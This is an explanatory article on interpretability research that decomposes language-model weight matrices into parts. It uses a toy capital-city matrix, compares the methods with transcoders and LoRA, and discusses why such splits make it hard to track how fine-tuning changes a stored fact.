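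Suppose the input (1, 0) stands for a question about France's capital and (0, 1) for one about Japan's, and the two outputs are scores for "Paris" and "Tokyo". One way to split a matrix that answers both questions is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

For the question about France, the French part gives (2, 0) and the Japanese part gives (0, 0), so we could remove all or half of the Japanese part without affecting the answer.

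But the parts could also be

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

These add up to the same matrix, but now the question about France needs both, because (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1). To choose between such splits, Bushnaq and colleagues penalize the number of parts each input needs, which here favours the split by country.

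Their method must also handle parts that cancel each other out. Suppose we add two parts to the split by country. When the question is about France, one adds 5 to the score of "Tokyo" and the other subtracts 5. The parts still sum to the same matrix. Removing both leaves the scores at (2, 0), so neither seems to be needed. But removing only the one that subtracts gives (2, 5), and the answer becomes "Tokyo". The researchers therefore require that the unneeded parts can be removed in any combination, including the most damaging one.

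To train for this, they use a second network that estimates how important each part is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. They then multiply every part by a number $m_c$:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

Here $v_c$ is the read direction and $u_c$ is the write direction. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while a part with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. Training picks some of these strengths at random and uses gradient ascent to find others that change the model's predictions as much as possible. It then adjusts the parts and their importance values to make these changes smaller. Another penalty discourages parts that many inputs need, because a single part could otherwise combine unrelated jobs. A leftover part makes up any difference between the sum of the parts and the original matrix, and training keeps this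 leftover small.

### A small model in ten thousand parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter transformer they had trained themselves. The result used about 10,000 parts across 24 matrices, with an average of 205 needed at each token. With all the parts switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the needed parts switched on, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

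The parts met the worst-case requirement only when the search for a damaging combination was short. The researchers measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts ruins the model. The researchers argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since a long enough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference from many idle parts. But they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

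A weaker test can produce a simpler explanation that leaves out much of the computation. In one example, the model had to predict the closing bracket after an opening angle bracket and two letters separated by a comma. With all the other parts off, 14 parts were enough to predict it. The same 14 failed completely when the search could switch other parts back on. The stricter test kept 162 parts for a similar prediction.

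The researchers also compared their weight parts with transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a wider one that learns to give similar outputs while using only a few units at a time. After their usual training, transcoders increased the model's loss more than the weight parts did at the same sparsity. That comparison favours the weight parts because they had trained on the model's final output. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, the best of them increased the loss less than the weight parts did, under the conditions the transcoders had trained for. One set added 0.23 to the loss, compared with 0.42 for the weight parts.

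Those transcoders were trained on clean activations from the original model. Transcoders trained this way added about 3 to the loss when each one took its input from the replacements before it. Others, trained on the output of earlier replacements, did badly on clean activations, apparently because they had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each layer does. The weight parts added between 0.32 and 0.42 to the loss under all the conditions tested.

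Bushnaq and colleagues edited one part of a model by hand to show that it could be done. They chose a part that was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with the one for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked but also affected other predictions. Compared with the hand edit, a LoRA correction trained on 10 examples did less damage to predictions on the text around the emoticons, but more to predictions on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA did less damage to both. The researchers had picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, so other behaviour may be harder to edit.

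The edit changed a general behavior. The other case studies covered pronouns, brackets and patterns of attention, and none of them isolated a memorized fact. The researchers also decomposed only one finished model, so they could not track how any part changed during an update. Their method left out the embeddings, which contain more than half of this model's parameters. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues studied, the embeddings stored the facts.

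### Parts tied to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, brought weight decomposition to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, but split only one of its matrices, the output matrix of attention in layer 17. They argue that the weights alone don't determine which split is right, and that activations can help because they show what the model represents when it uses the weights. In their method, each of 36,864 parts is paired with an activation feature that switches it on or off. If $x$ is the matrix's input and $g_c$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise, the reconstructed output is

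$$\hat y = \sum_c g_c\,(v_c^\top x)\,u_c$$

Training makes this sum match the matrix's real output and makes the same features reconstruct the model's activations. On average, 32 parts are active at each token.

To measure how interpretable the parts were, the researchers showed an AI judge four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Qwen, the judge was right 57% of the time. It was right 22% of the time for parts found with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and 60% of the time for parts from a transcoder, which Cao and colleagues treat as a special case of their method.

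They also removed the parts with the largest estimated effect on a chosen feature and divided the change in that feature by the change in the others. This ratio was 6.7 times as high as when they removed random parts, while the parts the older method picked did no better than random ones. But the new method's ratio was only 0.053, so the other features changed much more than the chosen one.

These scores don't show whether the model actually uses these parts. The odd-one-out test measures how similar the texts that activate a part are, not what the part does. The training also doesn't require the parts to add up to the weights, or to pass tests in which any combination of them is removed. If our small matrix only received questions about France, a sum of parts could match all its outputs and still be wrong about Japan. The older method has stricter requirements, but on Qwen it produced parts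 that the judge could hardly tell apart. So far, the more readable parts have passed fewer tests of whether they match the model's own computation.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. In one MLP layer, a part that responded to NBC, ABC and Fox was strongly connected to a part that responded to news in general. This is closer to stored knowledge than closing brackets is, but it only broadly associates organizations with a category. The researchers did not isolate a fact such as who owns NBC in either GPT-2 small or Qwen, and did not compare any model before and after an update.

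### Two accounts of one update

The choice of split affects what we can learn about an update. Suppose fine-tuning wrongly teaches our small matrix that the capital of France is Tokyo:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

In the split by country, the part for France now writes to "Tokyo" instead of "Paris", and the part for Japan is unchanged. In the other split, the part that reads (1, −1) has disappeared, and the part that reads (1, 1) now writes (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). Both splits describe the update exactly, but only the split by country makes it clear that the answer changed for France and not for Japan.

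LoRA corrections have the same ambiguity. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) shows that if a matrix is a product $UV^\top$, then for any invertible matrix $L$

$$(UL)(VL^{-\top})^\top = UV^\top$$

so there are infinitely many pairs of factors that give the same weights. The columns of the two trained LoRA matrices therefore don't have to correspond to separate facts. Singular value decomposition, the method used to find the largest direction in an update, narrows the choice by requiring the parts' directions to be at right angles and sorting the parts by size. But the keys of real facts overlap, so there is no reason to expect facts to lie at right angles. In our example, it can't even choose between the two splits, because both use perpendicular directions and parts of equal size.

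Penalizing the number of needed parts narrows the choice further, but doesn't seem to leave only one option for a real model. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model with different random seeds and looked for each part's closest match in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28. Identical parts would score 1, and untrained parts score 0.01. Transcoders trained the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81. The researchers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, and that agreement between runs may matter less than faithfulness.

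Disagreement between runs is a serious problem for tracking a fact, though. If two decompositions of the same model match this poorly, comparing decompositions from before and after fine-tuning wouldn't show which differences came from the fine-tuning.

One way to avoid this problem is to decompose the original model once and describe the update in terms of the resulting parts. Bushnaq and colleagues propose doing this for individual training steps, each of which might strengthen, weaken or alter existing parts, or create new ones. They also suggest decomposing only the difference between the old and new weights. Cao and colleagues propose combining weight parts with activation differences. Both groups leave these experiments to future work.
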